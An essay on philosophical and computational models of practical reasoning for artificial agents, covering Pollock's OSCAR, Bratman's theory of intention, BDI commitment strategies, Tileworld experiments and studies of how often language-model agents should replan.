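# Individualist and Social Models of Practical Reasoning for Artificial Agents

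## What practical reasoning is, and what separates individualist from social models

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as when a traveller chooses between the train and the car or a committee draws up a budget. It ends in a decision, a plan or a standing policy, whereas reasoning about what is true ends in a belief. Philosophers have written about practical reasoning since Aristotle. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up because a machine that acts on its own needs a procedure for choosing its actions.

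Most procedures for practical reasoning are designed for a single agent that chooses by its own beliefs and values. One of the most elaborate comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who wrote a computer program called OSCAR to show how a rational agent might think. David Hitchcock (2002), in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, judged Pollock's model better than its predecessors but found other agents almost entirely missing from it. Individualist and social models differ on whether one agent's standpoint is enough for good practical reasoning, or whether the model must also include dialogue, other people's interests, obligations and group membership as separate elements.

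### Deciding and believing

Hitchcock follows Pollock in using the name "epistemic reasoning" for reasoning about what to believe, which many philosophers call theoretical. We judge a step in epistemic reasoning by how well the premises support the truth of the conclusion: they may guarantee it, or only make it probable. That test has no grip on a decision. "Let's invite them to dinner next Saturday" can be wise or foolish, far-sighted or short-sighted, but it cannot be true or false. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, drew much the same line when he wrote that we sort opinions into true and false and choices into good and bad. (He blurs it later in the same work, where he credits the practical intellect with a truth of its own, "truth in agreement with right desire".)

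A decision can be restated as a judgement, such as "We ought to invite them to dinner," but Hitchcock doubts that any fact could make such a judgement true. Investigation can show that we have not seen these friends for months and that the calendar is empty on Saturday, but not that we ought to invite them. Many philosophers would disagree, including the realists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, who believe that there are facts about what we have reason to do that hold whatever we think about them. Hitchcock's second argument holds even if the realists are right. Accepting the judgement is different from making the decision, because a person can say without contradiction, "We ought to invite them, but let's not."

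Philosophers also disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a judgement about what one ought to do, an intention, or the act itself. What matters more for designing an agent is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, all three views require practical reason to include some capacity to change what the agent intends, so a program that only printed correct sentences about what ought to happen would not yet be deciding anything.

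Hitchcock orders the things an agent can decide on, starting with a simple physical action such as raising an arm, then a series of actions. Next come plans, which are intentions to act later and may be only partly worked out, and then plans with conditions or alternatives built in. A policy is more general still, since it applies whenever certain conditions hold, such as crossing a street only when it is safe. Hitchcock treats an action as a plan with one component and a plan as a policy for one occasion, so on his account all practical reasoning aims at some agent adopting a policy.

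At the top level, Hitchcock puts the decisions of organisations, such as an academic department, a municipal government or the board of a company. Moving up through the lower levels makes the thing being decided more complex, while this last step changes who decides. He notes that the agent who adopts a policy need not be the same as the individuals who do the reasoning. A board reasoning on behalf of a company is an obvious case. A model of a single reasoner can be made more complicated to cover all the lower levels, but it is much less clear that this would work for organisations.

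### From an end to an act

The oldest model of good practical reasoning combines a desire for some end with beliefs about how to attain it. In Aristotle's version, deliberation works backwards from the end. A doctor takes healing as his end, without deliberating about whether to heal, and asks what would bring it about. If several means would do, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring *that* about, and so on until he reaches something he can simply do. Aristotle compares this to the analysis of a geometrical construction, in which the last step found is the first step carried out. If a step turns out to be impossible, for example because it requires money that nobody can supply, the deliberator gives up.

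A delivery robot could reason in the same way. Suppose its end is to deliver a parcel to a certain doorstep. To do that it must reach the door, to reach the door it must cross the park, and to cross the park it must turn left out of the depot. It can turn left, so it stops deliberating and does so.

David Hume gave the model its classic modern defence. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argues that reason discovers causes and effects, but that these discoveries do not move us unless we already care about the effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts; arithmetic alone would not motivate him to do it. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thinks a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not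 exist, or if the person who has it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, the understanding can neither justify the passion nor condemn it. Hume accepts that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched therefore breaks no rule of reason.

Aristotle holds that good choice needs both true reasoning and right desire, so an agent who chooses excellent means to a wicked end has still chosen badly. Without the requirement of right desire, what remains is instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to the ends one has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), virtually everyone accepts this as a part of practical rationality. Whether it is the whole of practical rationality is contested.

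Two of the encyclopedia's examples show why the thesis matters. In the first, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. She is coherent in reaching for the bottle, although on one natural view she has no reason to drink what is in it. In the second, a madman wants a nuclear war and knows that a certain button will start one. He is coherent in intending to press it and, unlike the woman, would not be corrected by better information. If instrumental rationality is all there is, he has made no error of reason, and neither has anyone who refuses to act morally when morality does not serve their ends.

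Artificial intelligence largely inherited this view. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) described rational behaviour as producing actions that further an agent's goals, given its conception of the world. But they also gave the agent's plans a separate role from its beliefs and goals.

### The expected-value formula

Backward search works well when there is one end and the means are reliable. Usually an agent has several things to care about and no certainty that any route will get it what it wants. Decision theory handles this with numbers. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, states the standard version:

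EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O given A), summed over all the possible outcomes O

Here A is an action, and the outcomes form a list from which exactly one will happen. U(O) is the numerical value of outcome O, and prob(O given A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent performs A. The expected value EV(A) is the average of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Under the theory, the agent should choose an action if no alternative has a higher expected value, a rule Pollock calls the optimality prescription.

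Suppose the delivery robot can set out through the park or by the road. The park is quicker, but sometimes a locked gate forces the robot to turn back. The robot's designers value an on-time delivery at 10, a late one at 4 and no delivery at 0.

| Action | On time (10) | Late (4) | Undelivered (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out through the park | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Set out by the road | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 5.8 |

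The robot should take the park. But if the designers value a late parcel at 6 instead of 4, the park comes to 6.6 and the road to 7.2, so the robot should take the road. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. The formula therefore requires more than a ranking; it requires a measure of *how much* better one outcome is than another.

The wording "set out" also matters. Pollock imagines choosing between a film and a book when there is an even chance that a bus strike will keep him from reaching the cinema. The expected value of *going to the film* averages only over what happens if he does go, so it ignores the chance that the strike stops him. Decision analysts usually avoid this problem by evaluating the attempt instead, as the table does. Pollock thinks this doesn't always work, because an agent may be unable even to try.

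The formula does not specify what its probabilities and utilities represent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several interpretations. The probabilities may be the agent's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Contemporary decision theorists typically treat utility as a measure of the agent's own preferences, but John Broome treats it as a measure of what is objectively better. The usual reading, in which U measures the agent's own preferences, makes the formula part of an individualist model.

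### What counts as an autonomous artificial agent

In *Planning Agents*, Pollock defines agents as entities that act upon the world and says the essence of a rational agent is the ability to make and execute plans. In his view, gathering knowledge serves that ability. His example of a sophisticated autonomous agent, in *Against Optimality*, is a rover exploring a largely unknown planet.

"Autonomous" has meant different things. In an older usage, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns for itself. Pollock thought this emphasis was a distraction, because a machine that learns is still running a program for learning. Recent writers mostly mean something closer to independence from supervision. *Levels of Autonomy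 for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and separates this from what the agent's tools let it do. For example, a program that does sums in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, is highly autonomous even though it can do very little.

The agents now in wide use are large language models connected to software tools. *ASTELD* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model system that keeps information between interactions, plans several steps towards a user's goals, uses outside tools to carry out those plans, and can act without a person approving each step. These agents vary widely in autonomy. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent systems, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5.

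An artificial agent, in a sense broad enough to cover both the rover and the browser agent, is an artificial system that selects and carries out actions towards some goal without a person approving each one. The system need not choose the goal itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that for now people mostly set the goals, as a passenger sets a driverless car's destination, and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan.

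Models of practical reasoning apply differently to these two generations of machine. OSCAR was meant to run on its theory, so the theory both describes the program and sets a standard for it. A language model can meet all four features in *ASTELD*'s definition without calculating an expected value, so for such an agent the theory is mainly a standard for judging what it does. Words like "believes" and "wants" need similar care. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of language-model agents at work, uses them only for observable behaviour and the agents' reports about themselves, which is a sensible rule.

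### Individualist and social models

In an individualist model, an agent's own beliefs, values and plans determine what it is rational for that agent to do. A social model gives communication, others' interests, obligations to others or group membership a separate role in the reasoning. The distinction does not depend on whether the agent is selfish or kind.

With its original values, the robot goes through the park. Suppose children play there and have to scatter whenever it comes past. The robot's calculation doesn't include this effect on them. A considerate designer could deduct 1 from the value of every outcome of the park route, which would lower the route's expected value from 6.4 to 5.4, and the robot would then take the road at 5.8. The robot would now behave well, but its reasoning would have the same structure as before. The children count only because U happens to include them.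 If the designer had left the deduction at zero, the model would have given no grounds for calling that a mistake.

Hitchcock illustrates this point with the parents of a small baby. Most parents would like a situation better if the baby were healthy, quite apart from their own convenience, and Pollock's model can represent that. But if a parent is indifferent to whether the baby is sick, the model provides no basis for rational criticism of that indifference. This is what Hitchcock means when he calls the model "egoistic". He also calls it "solipsistic" and "unsocial". The tradition behind the model never assumed selfish desires either. Hume lists benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature, and expected-utility theory applies equally to someone who would die to save their child.

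The distinction is more than bookkeeping, because the two structures have different consequences when the agent's values change. A defender of individualism may object that a designer who can put the children into U can also put in promises, group decisions and everything else, and perhaps one can always find numbers that reproduce a given pattern of behaviour. But suppose the robot's operator has promised the school next to the park that the robot will stay out during the lunch break. If the promise is only an entry in U, a robot whose values no longer include it has no reason left to stay out. If the promise is an obligation to the school, it stands until the school gives it up, even if the robot's values change. The two kinds of agent might behave identically for years before such a change revealed the difference.

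A model can be social in some respects and individualist in others. Aristotle's deliberator consults others on important questions because he distrusts his own judgement, and he counts what his friends can do among the things in his power, but they are helping him find the means to an end he already has. A robot that negotiates with other robots over who may use a narrow bridge is in a similar position if it bargains purely for its own deliveries. What the others tell it can change its decision, but their interests matter to it only as obstacles or leverage. Conversely, a robot could give every resident's interests the same fixed weight as its owner's without ever exchanging a message with anyone. A robot might also belong to a fleet that settles its routes by vote, yet base each of its own votes on which result it prefers.

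## Intentions as commitments an agent makes to itself

At the depot, the delivery robot compared the park with the road and chose the park. It could repeat the comparison at every corner. This would do no harm if the robot had unlimited computing power, but a real robot would lose time, and someone might lock the park gate while it calculated. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, call such an agent resource-bounded. They propose letting the agent's earlier decisions limit how much it has to think about later. A decision can do that only if it persists in the agent, and the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that it persists as an intention, which is neither a desire nor a belief.

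### What an intention adds to desire and belief

Bratman developed the theory in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. It concerns future-directed intentions, such as an intention formed on Monday to go to the coast on Saturday.

Suppose Ana wants to spend Saturday at the coast and also wants to spend it finishing a report. She can have both desires all week without either settling what she will do. Once she intends to go to the coast, the question is settled unless something reopens it. Bratman describes a desire as only a potential influence on conduct, whereas an intention controls conduct. If Ana still intends to go when Saturday comes, and is able to, she will at least try. An intention is also more than a belief about what will happen, since Ana may be certain that she will get sunburnt at the coast without intending to.

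Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), points out that we sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that our desires and beliefs make equally attractive. This counts against the view that an intention is a combination of desire and belief, such as a strongest desire plus a belief that one will act on it. Suppose two trains would suit Ana equally well and she picks the earlier one. Her prior desires and beliefs did not favour that train, yet she now sets her alarm for it. A defender of the combination view can reply that choosing gave her a new belief, that she will be on the earlier train. But that belief alone would not make her work out how to catch it. If she expected to be on it only because her brother always drags her along, she could leave the arrangements to him.

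Ana's intention also shapes her later reasoning. It gives her new problems to solve, such as how to reach the station, and rules out options that would keep her at home. She can take the trip for granted when she plans her Sunday. None of this requires a complete plan. Bratman and colleagues give the example of an agent who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and also to buy a book. The two plans are compatible if she has left open how to pay for the book, but they conflict if she decides to pay in cash.

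### A filter in front of deliberation

The 1988 architecture turns these roles into parts of a program. Researchers know it as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. (Martha Pollack, one of its designers, is not John Pollock, the author of OSCAR.) It is an early BDI model, that is, a model of an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe these as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. An option passes through IRMA as follows:

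1. The means-end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes ways to complete it. If the agent intends to get hold of a certain book, it might propose the bookshop and the library. It can do this at any time before the gap in the plan threatens the plan's success.
2. A separate component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, whether the change is welcome or threatening.
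3. The compatibility filter checks each option against the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
4. The filter override runs alongside the filter. It contains the conditions under which an incompatible option should get a hearing anyway. If the option meets one of them, the act that the agent had intended comes up for reconsideration.
5. Deliberation weighs the options that remain and produces an intention, which joins the agent's plans. The agent may decide to keep its old intention.

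The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. The designers suggest that it might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. They also accept filters that let some incompatible options through or block some compatible ones.

Setting the override is harder. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers reconsideration and bold when it does not. They illustrate the consequences with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has gone to fix a blank display and has brought a new picture tube, assuming that the old one has burnt out.

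| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | How it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Saves a tube, so caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | The slight gain doesn't cover the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | Deliberation wasted |
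| A spare tube, inferior to the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, quick to compare | Carries on | Misses a gain worth having |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Carries on | Boldness pays, because comparing would have held up other work |

In the last case Rosie installs the inferior tube. The designers see no fault in that because they evaluate the whole course of conduct, including the time spent thinking, while under the optimality prescription only the tubes are compared. No override could trigger reconsideration in exactly the cases where it is worthwhile, because the agent would have to deliberate to identify those cases. A designer can therefore only choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider before using one, and if the available tubes are nearly alike, Rosie should usually keep to the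 plan.

This means judging a habit of reconsideration by its results over many cases, and then judging single decisions by whether they fit the habit. Bratman later conjectured that an unrestricted two-tier theory of this kind might suit the design of artificial planners, although he preferred a more restricted one for reflective agents like us.

### When an agent may drop an intention

IRMA leaves open how persistent an intention should be. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), addressed this by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to be true later, believes it is not true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will. They call this fanatical commitment. In a relativized version, the agent may also drop the goal when it believes some further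 condition holds. A robot might give up fetching an umbrella once it believes the rain has stopped.

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals over time, a more careful reduction than the one Bratman attacked. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) instead treats intention as a third basic attitude alongside belief and goals. It represents each situation an agent thinks possible as a tree of branching futures. The agent's goals pick out the branches it would like to follow, and its intentions pick out the branches it has chosen. In this logic, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled, believing that pain always comes with a filling, without intending the pain.

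Rao and Georgeff then define three commitment strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while that intention remains one of its goals.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cake to a house across a river. The customer cancels the order at 10:00, and at 10:30 a flood destroys the only bridge.

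| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, customer cancels | Drives on | Drives on | Turns back |
| 10:30, bridge destroyed | Keeps trying to cross | Turns back | Already on its way home |

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend only what is among its goals, and it must believe those goals are possible. So the single-minded robot must keep the delivery as a goal after the cancellation, and the blind robot must go on believing that there is some way across. The logic also includes an axiom that no agent holds an intention forever. Rao and Georgeff use this axiom and the definition of blind commitment to prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The blind robot would therefore come to believe, falsely, that it had delivered the cake, which would still be on board because the bridge is gone.

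They also describe a mixed strategy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its ends but will not reconsider a means once it has chosen it. None of the three definitions accounts for the time and computation that deliberation takes, so a designer cannot use them to decide how often an agent should check whether its intention still makes sense.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

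Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and environment, both with adjustable settings, to study such questions by experiment. The environment changes unpredictably while the robot works. They hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think depends largely on the environment.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how firmly an agent should commit to its plans. They used a simplified Tileworld, a grid where holes appeared and disappeared and the agent scored points by reaching a hole before it was gone. They measured the agent's effectiveness as the fraction of available points it collected, and varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent. Bold agents finished the current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents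 did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time rethinking sound plans. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, since a bold agent would keep walking towards a hole that had disappeared.

A rough calculation, which is not Kinny and Georgeff's, helps to show how much more often an agent should reconsider as its world speeds up. Let planning take as long as c moves, and let r be the chance, at each move, of a change that spoils the current plan. An agent that replans every n moves spends c/n on planning for each move it makes. A change will come, on average, halfway between two replannings, so the agent also wastes about rn/2 per move on a spoiled plan. The total is smallest when

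n = √(2c/r)

With c = 2 and r = 0.01, the agent should replan every 20 moves, losing a total of 0.2 moves per move made. Replanning after every move would lose about 2. If the world changes four times as fast, the best interval halves to 10 moves. If planning instead takes four times as long, the interval doubles to 40.

The formula assumes that the agent replans on a fixed schedule and notices nothing in between. An agent that could easily see that its hole had disappeared would do better to replan then, which is the purpose of IRMA's override. The approximation also becomes inaccurate when several changes are likely between replannings.

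### How often language-model agents should replan

Language-model agents face a similar choice. ReAct, a common way to run them, makes the model reason before every action, which is about as cautious as an agent can be. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) compared this with planning less often. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in a maze-like graph, where it could see only the nearby parts, and in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. They instructed it never to plan, to plan before every action, or to plan at fixed intervals. Intermediate frequencies gave the best results over 100 random seeds in each environment.

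Both environments wait while the model thinks, so time pressure cannot explain why constant planning did worse. The researchers attribute much of the loss to instability, because a model that keeps writing new and imperfect plans tends to abandon a route halfway. In the graph, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most. Besides saving time, intentions here protect the agent from its own inconsistent judgement, a benefit the Tileworld experiments did not test. Paglieri and colleagues found the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in another text game, but all these models are old by now, and a model that planned more consistently might lose less by replanning often.

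The model did not reliably follow instructions to plan only when necessary, and often planned at every step or not at all. The researchers then trained a smaller 8-billion-parameter model, first on examples that mixed steps with and without planning, then with reinforcement learning in Crafter. It slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 to 0.379, while generating 85% fewer tokens.

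Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, used three models to test how far ahead an agent should commit itself when part of the world is hidden. In one task, which used 100 nine-room floor plans, the agent had to find a coin without knowing how the rooms connected. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as they had observed. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. The two approaches had similar success rates. When the aggressive agents received accurate statistics about the layout, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the conservative ones, but they still made more failed moves. Without the statistics, they saved few calls.

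Because the rooms never moved, this tests how much of a plan to leave open, not how to respond to change. It did show a danger in committing early. Some of the aggressive agents wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program and included likely connections almost as if they were facts. The statistics were accurate, so Huang and colleagues could only infer the effect of inaccurate ones. They also tried agents that began aggressively and turned conservative after a set number of failures. When the model wrote its own plans, this switch reduced failed moves and kept the number of calls close to that of the aggressive agents.

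The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) still lists how often robots should replan in a changing environment as an open problem. It suggests that robots commit to a plan for longer when moving predictably through free space, and check it sooner when they are about to touch objects or take irreversible actions.

An agent can replan well without having intentions in the BDI sense. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that a field recording the present task, as found in current agent software, is not a commitment unless the system also records why the task remains active and what would justify suspending or abandoning it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) sketches one way to meet that standard. The system checks a candidate goal before adopting it, perhaps by asking a person to approve it, and then carries out the plan step by step unless a specified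 trigger, such as new evidence or excessive risk, causes it to reconsider.

### Who can release the agent

All these designs deal with internal commitment, an agent's persistence in its own intention. The agent may drop the intention without wronging anyone. Rao and Georgeff's strategies refer only to the agent's own beliefs and goals. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. That is sensible for an agent managing its own time, but it also lets the agent change the conditions under which it drops an intention.

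An open-minded delivery robot would keep its operator's promise to the school, to stay out of the park at lunchtime, only while staying out remained one of its goals. A blindly committed robot would stay out, but would continue to do so even after the school had changed its mind and asked for a lunchtime delivery. In neither case could the school hold the robot to the promise or release it.

Cohen and Levesque's relativized commitment comes closer. A designer could make the robot keep its intention until it believes that the school has released it, and the robot would behave correctly in both cases. But the school's consent would matter only because the designer had chosen it as the condition. If someone later replaced that condition with "until the detour costs more than five minutes", the new rule would be just as good an internal commitment as the old one. The model could not represent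 this change as a wrong to the school, because it does not include social commitments, which the robot would owe to the school and could not cancel by itself.

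## How Pollock's agent forms its values and goals

The BDI designs explain how long a robot should persist with a delivery, but they explain little about why it should want to deliver anything. John Pollock wanted a theory of where an agent's goals come from and when it should give them up. He developed it partly by writing OSCAR, a LISP program, and set out the part about practical reasoning in his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry*. *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* (Hitchcock, 1999) explains that Pollock was trying to build a person. He believed that a machine with this architecture would have thoughts and feelings much like ours, and the same moral standing.

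In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock describes the agent's life as a loop. The agent forms beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes the situation it believes it is in, and acts to reach a situation it will like more. The act changes the surroundings, and the loop begins again. Pollock arrived at this design by asking what equipment an agent would need to do its job. The job could be something other than survival, as it would be for a kamikaze robot warrior, but he thought agents with very different jobs would need much the same equipment.

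Pollock assumes that rationality exists to make the world more to its possessor's liking. This gives the agent's reasoning an aim but leaves open what the agent likes. The designer of the kamikaze robot would have to give it likings that lead it to its target.

### One rover, seven states

Hitchcock counts seven kinds of state in Pollock's model. Suppose a planetary rover is looking for traces of ancient water. It has *beliefs*, for example that there is layered rock on a nearby ridge and that its battery is full. It forms them from its sensor readings and by reasoning from what it already believes. Beliefs affect all the other states, and the rover should revise a belief when the evidence goes against it.

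A *situation-liking* is the degree to which the agent likes its present situation as a whole. In people this is a feeling, but OSCAR represents it as a real number. According to *MANUAL Chapter 2* of the program's documentation, a component called the situation-evaluator computes this number partly from the agent's beliefs. The number gives the rover a reason to change its situation or leave it alone, and all the rover's other evaluations ultimately depend on it.

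The rover can criticise a situation-liking only by criticising the beliefs behind it. If the battery gauge is stuck at "full", the rover likes its situation more than it should. Pollock therefore makes the agent aim at *likability*, which is how much it would like the situation if it had true beliefs about everything relevant. A rover with this aim would gain nothing by jamming its own gauge. Pollock makes the same point in *Evaluative Cognition* (2001) with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can make any experience seem real. Pollock would not enter it to enjoy the illusion of having found a unified theory of physics, because he wants to actually find one.

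A *feature-liking* is a liking for a type of situation, such as being near layered rock or in the shade. The rover needs feature-likings because it has no time to work out what makes each situation likable. It uses them to pick goals and compare plans. Pollock speculates that people may acquire them by imagining a situation and noticing how they respond.

Feature-likings can be wrong. Pollock describes a woman who travels abroad for years without enjoying it and still says she really likes foreign travel. The rover might similarly have come to like shade because the first shaded sites it visited kept its instruments cool. If shade now mostly leaves the rover short of power, the rover should drop the liking, because the expected likability of shaded situations is low.

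A *primitive desire* sets a goal and starts the agent planning. The rover may reason that it would like having a sample of the layered rock, and so come to want one. The rover also has built-in "optative dispositions", which propose goals without reasoning, as hunger does in people. OSCAR repeatedly runs its input through these dispositions and adds the resulting desires to its queue of things to reason about, as *MANUAL Chapter 3* sets out.

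An agent can criticise a primitive desire on the ground that its goal has a low expected value compared with the alternatives. In a fully rational agent, this conclusion would extinguish the desire, and concluding that a goal has a comparatively high expected value would create a desire for it. People often don't respond this way. Pollock, for example, knew that he always enjoyed skiing when he went, yet he felt no desire to go, which he considered irrational.

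The rover wants the sample, so it adopts a partial plan to reach the ridge, drill and store what it finds. This gives it an *intention*, which plays much the same role as in Bratman's theory. On the 1995 account, the rover should adopt the plan only if the plan's expected likability is at least as great as that of any rival under consideration. The intention then produces *instrumental desires*, such as wanting a route up the ridge, which start further planning. A flaw in the plan counts against both the intention and the instrumental desires.

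The plan may still leave the timing open, so the rover needs a *present-tense action desire*, a desire to do something now, to make it act. The agent acts on the strongest such desire. When the desire comes from a plan, its strength should match the value of the part of the plan that remains. Suppose the sample has a value of 10, the drive −2 and the drilling −3. The remaining plan is worth 5 before the drive and 7 after it. If the rover's desire to recharge has strength 6, the rover will recharge first if it has not set out, but drill first if it is already on the ridge.

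An action desire that comes from a plan is open to the same criticism as the plan. If the desire comes from an optative disposition, the agent can ask whether acting on it would make its life more likable. Pollock seems to assume that the strength of these built-in desires will match their expected value. Hitchcock finds this implausible, because someone rationing a small supply of water may have a fierce desire to drink and only a weak desire to wait. Pollock apparently expects reasoning to remove the fierce desire in a fully rational agent. Hitchcock thinks an agent could also rationally keep the desire and override it.

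### Quick and inflexible modules

Optative dispositions are one example of what Pollock calls Q&I ("quick and inflexible") modules. Another is the ability to predict where a baseball will go, since a player doesn't have time to calculate its parabola. According to Pollock, such modules are fast partly because they rely on assumptions about the environment. The baseball module relies on nothing being in the way, so it gives the wrong answer when the ball is about to hit a tree. Hitchcock also includes feature-likings, conditioning, and emotions such as embarrassment and indignation among the modules that guide action.

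The rover might have a module that stops its wheels as soon as they slip. On loose sand this keeps the rover from digging itself in, and careful reasoning would come too late. But if the rover slips while crossing the path of a rockfall, stopping is the worst thing it can do. A fully rational agent therefore lets reasoning override its modules. The module still has to act by default, because waiting for reasoning to approve each action would make it slow. Sometimes, then, the harm will come before the rover has finished thinking.

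People often fail to override their modules. In *Publications*, Pollock (2013) summarizes one of his later papers, which traces practical irrationality to a general difficulty in overriding conditioned feature-likings. A designer could make overriding easier for a robot than it is for people. The robot would then rely more on its reasoning, and faulty reasoning could lead it to override a reflex that protects it.

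### From comparisons to a scale

An artificial agent can use the numbers its evaluator produces as the utilities in the expected-value formula. People have no such numbers available, so Pollock proposes to build them from comparisons. He thinks we have a "quantitative feel" for our likings, which lets us tell, given four situations A, B, C and D, whether we prefer B to A by more than we prefer D to C.

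Suppose Ana remembers a walk by the sea, an evening reading at home, a wait for a bus and an hour in the dentist's chair, in order from most to least liked. To her, the step from the bus stop to reading feels as large as the step from reading to the sea. The step from the dentist to the bus stop feels as large as the step from the bus stop to the sea. If we set the bus stop at 0 and reading at 1, the sea is at 2 and the dentist is at −2.

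| Situation | Liking | The same likings on another scale |
|---|---|---|
| Walk by the sea | 2 | 50 |
| Reading at home | 1 | 40 |
| Waiting for a bus | 0 | 30 |
| Dentist's chair | −2 | 10 |

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the steps are fixed. Ana can now compare reading at home with a trip that has a 70% chance of getting her to the sea and a 30% chance of leaving her at the bus stop. The trip has an expected value of 1.4 on the first scale, against 1 for reading at home, and 44 against 40 on the second, so she should go.

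Hitchcock finds it plausible that people can make these comparisons, but doubts the complicated further assumptions that Pollock needs to turn them into a scale. Ana's case gives exact values because her steps are equal. If she had judged only that the step from the dentist to the bus stop was larger than the step from the bus stop to reading, the dentist's value could be anything below −1. She would need to compare many more situations to narrow it down, and her judgements would all have to be consistent with one another.

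When Hitchcock asked people how good they were feeling on a scale of 1 to 10, he was surprised that they had no difficulty answering. But expected-value calculations also require the step from 2 to 3 to be as large as the step from 8 to 9, and the ease with which people answer doesn't show that it is.

Pollock replies that people routinely handle quantities without numbers. We can see that one line is twice as long as another, or draw a figure whose area is roughly the average of three irregular ones. He suggests that a Q&I module combines likings and probabilities in a similar way, though he admits that a numerical method of measuring value still has to be worked out. The comparison with length is helpful but incomplete, because we can check a judgement of length with a ruler and have no such check for liking.

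### Why a stored ranking would be too large

Many economists and philosophers start from preferences instead. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage independently showed that an agent's preferences determine a numerical scale if they include preferences between wagers and satisfy certain axioms. Pollock accepts this result but denies that an agent could store its values as a preference ranking and calculate the numbers from it. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he calls basing values on preferences "computationally impossible". His 2001 paper gives the argument in detail.

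Suppose 30 yes-or-no features of a situation matter to the rover. The ranking must include combinations of features, because the rover cannot work out where two features rank together from where they rank separately. Pollock lets the ranking omit irrelevant features and still arrives at 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁸. This is an overcount because it includes contradictory combinations, such as a battery that is both charged and not charged. If each feature can be present, absent or unmentioned, there are 3³⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is still far more than the 10⁹ bits he cites as an estimate of human memory. With 150 features, the number of entries rises to about 4 × 10⁷¹.

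Storing values as numbers takes much less space because Pollock's agent can add them. For 150 features, the agent needs only about 300 entries, one for each feature's presence and one for its absence, plus any exceptions. It assumes that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts unless it has stored a different figure. For example, eating ice cream straight after a dill pickle needs its own entry because its value differs from that sum.

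When two stored combinations overlap, the agent adds their values and subtracts the value of the part they share. If a rock sample is worth 6 to the rover, a sealed sample 9 and a labelled sample 8, a sample that is both sealed and labelled is worth 9 + 8 − 6 = 11. If the seal would cover the label, the rover stores a lower value for the combination.

The saving depends on exceptions being rare. If most features affected one another's value, the list of numbers would also become enormous. Pollock argues that adding values is a reasonable default because we normally assume familiar causes will keep working when circumstances change, unless we have evidence that they won't. This justifies relying on the default where no exception is stored, but it doesn't show that exceptions are rare.

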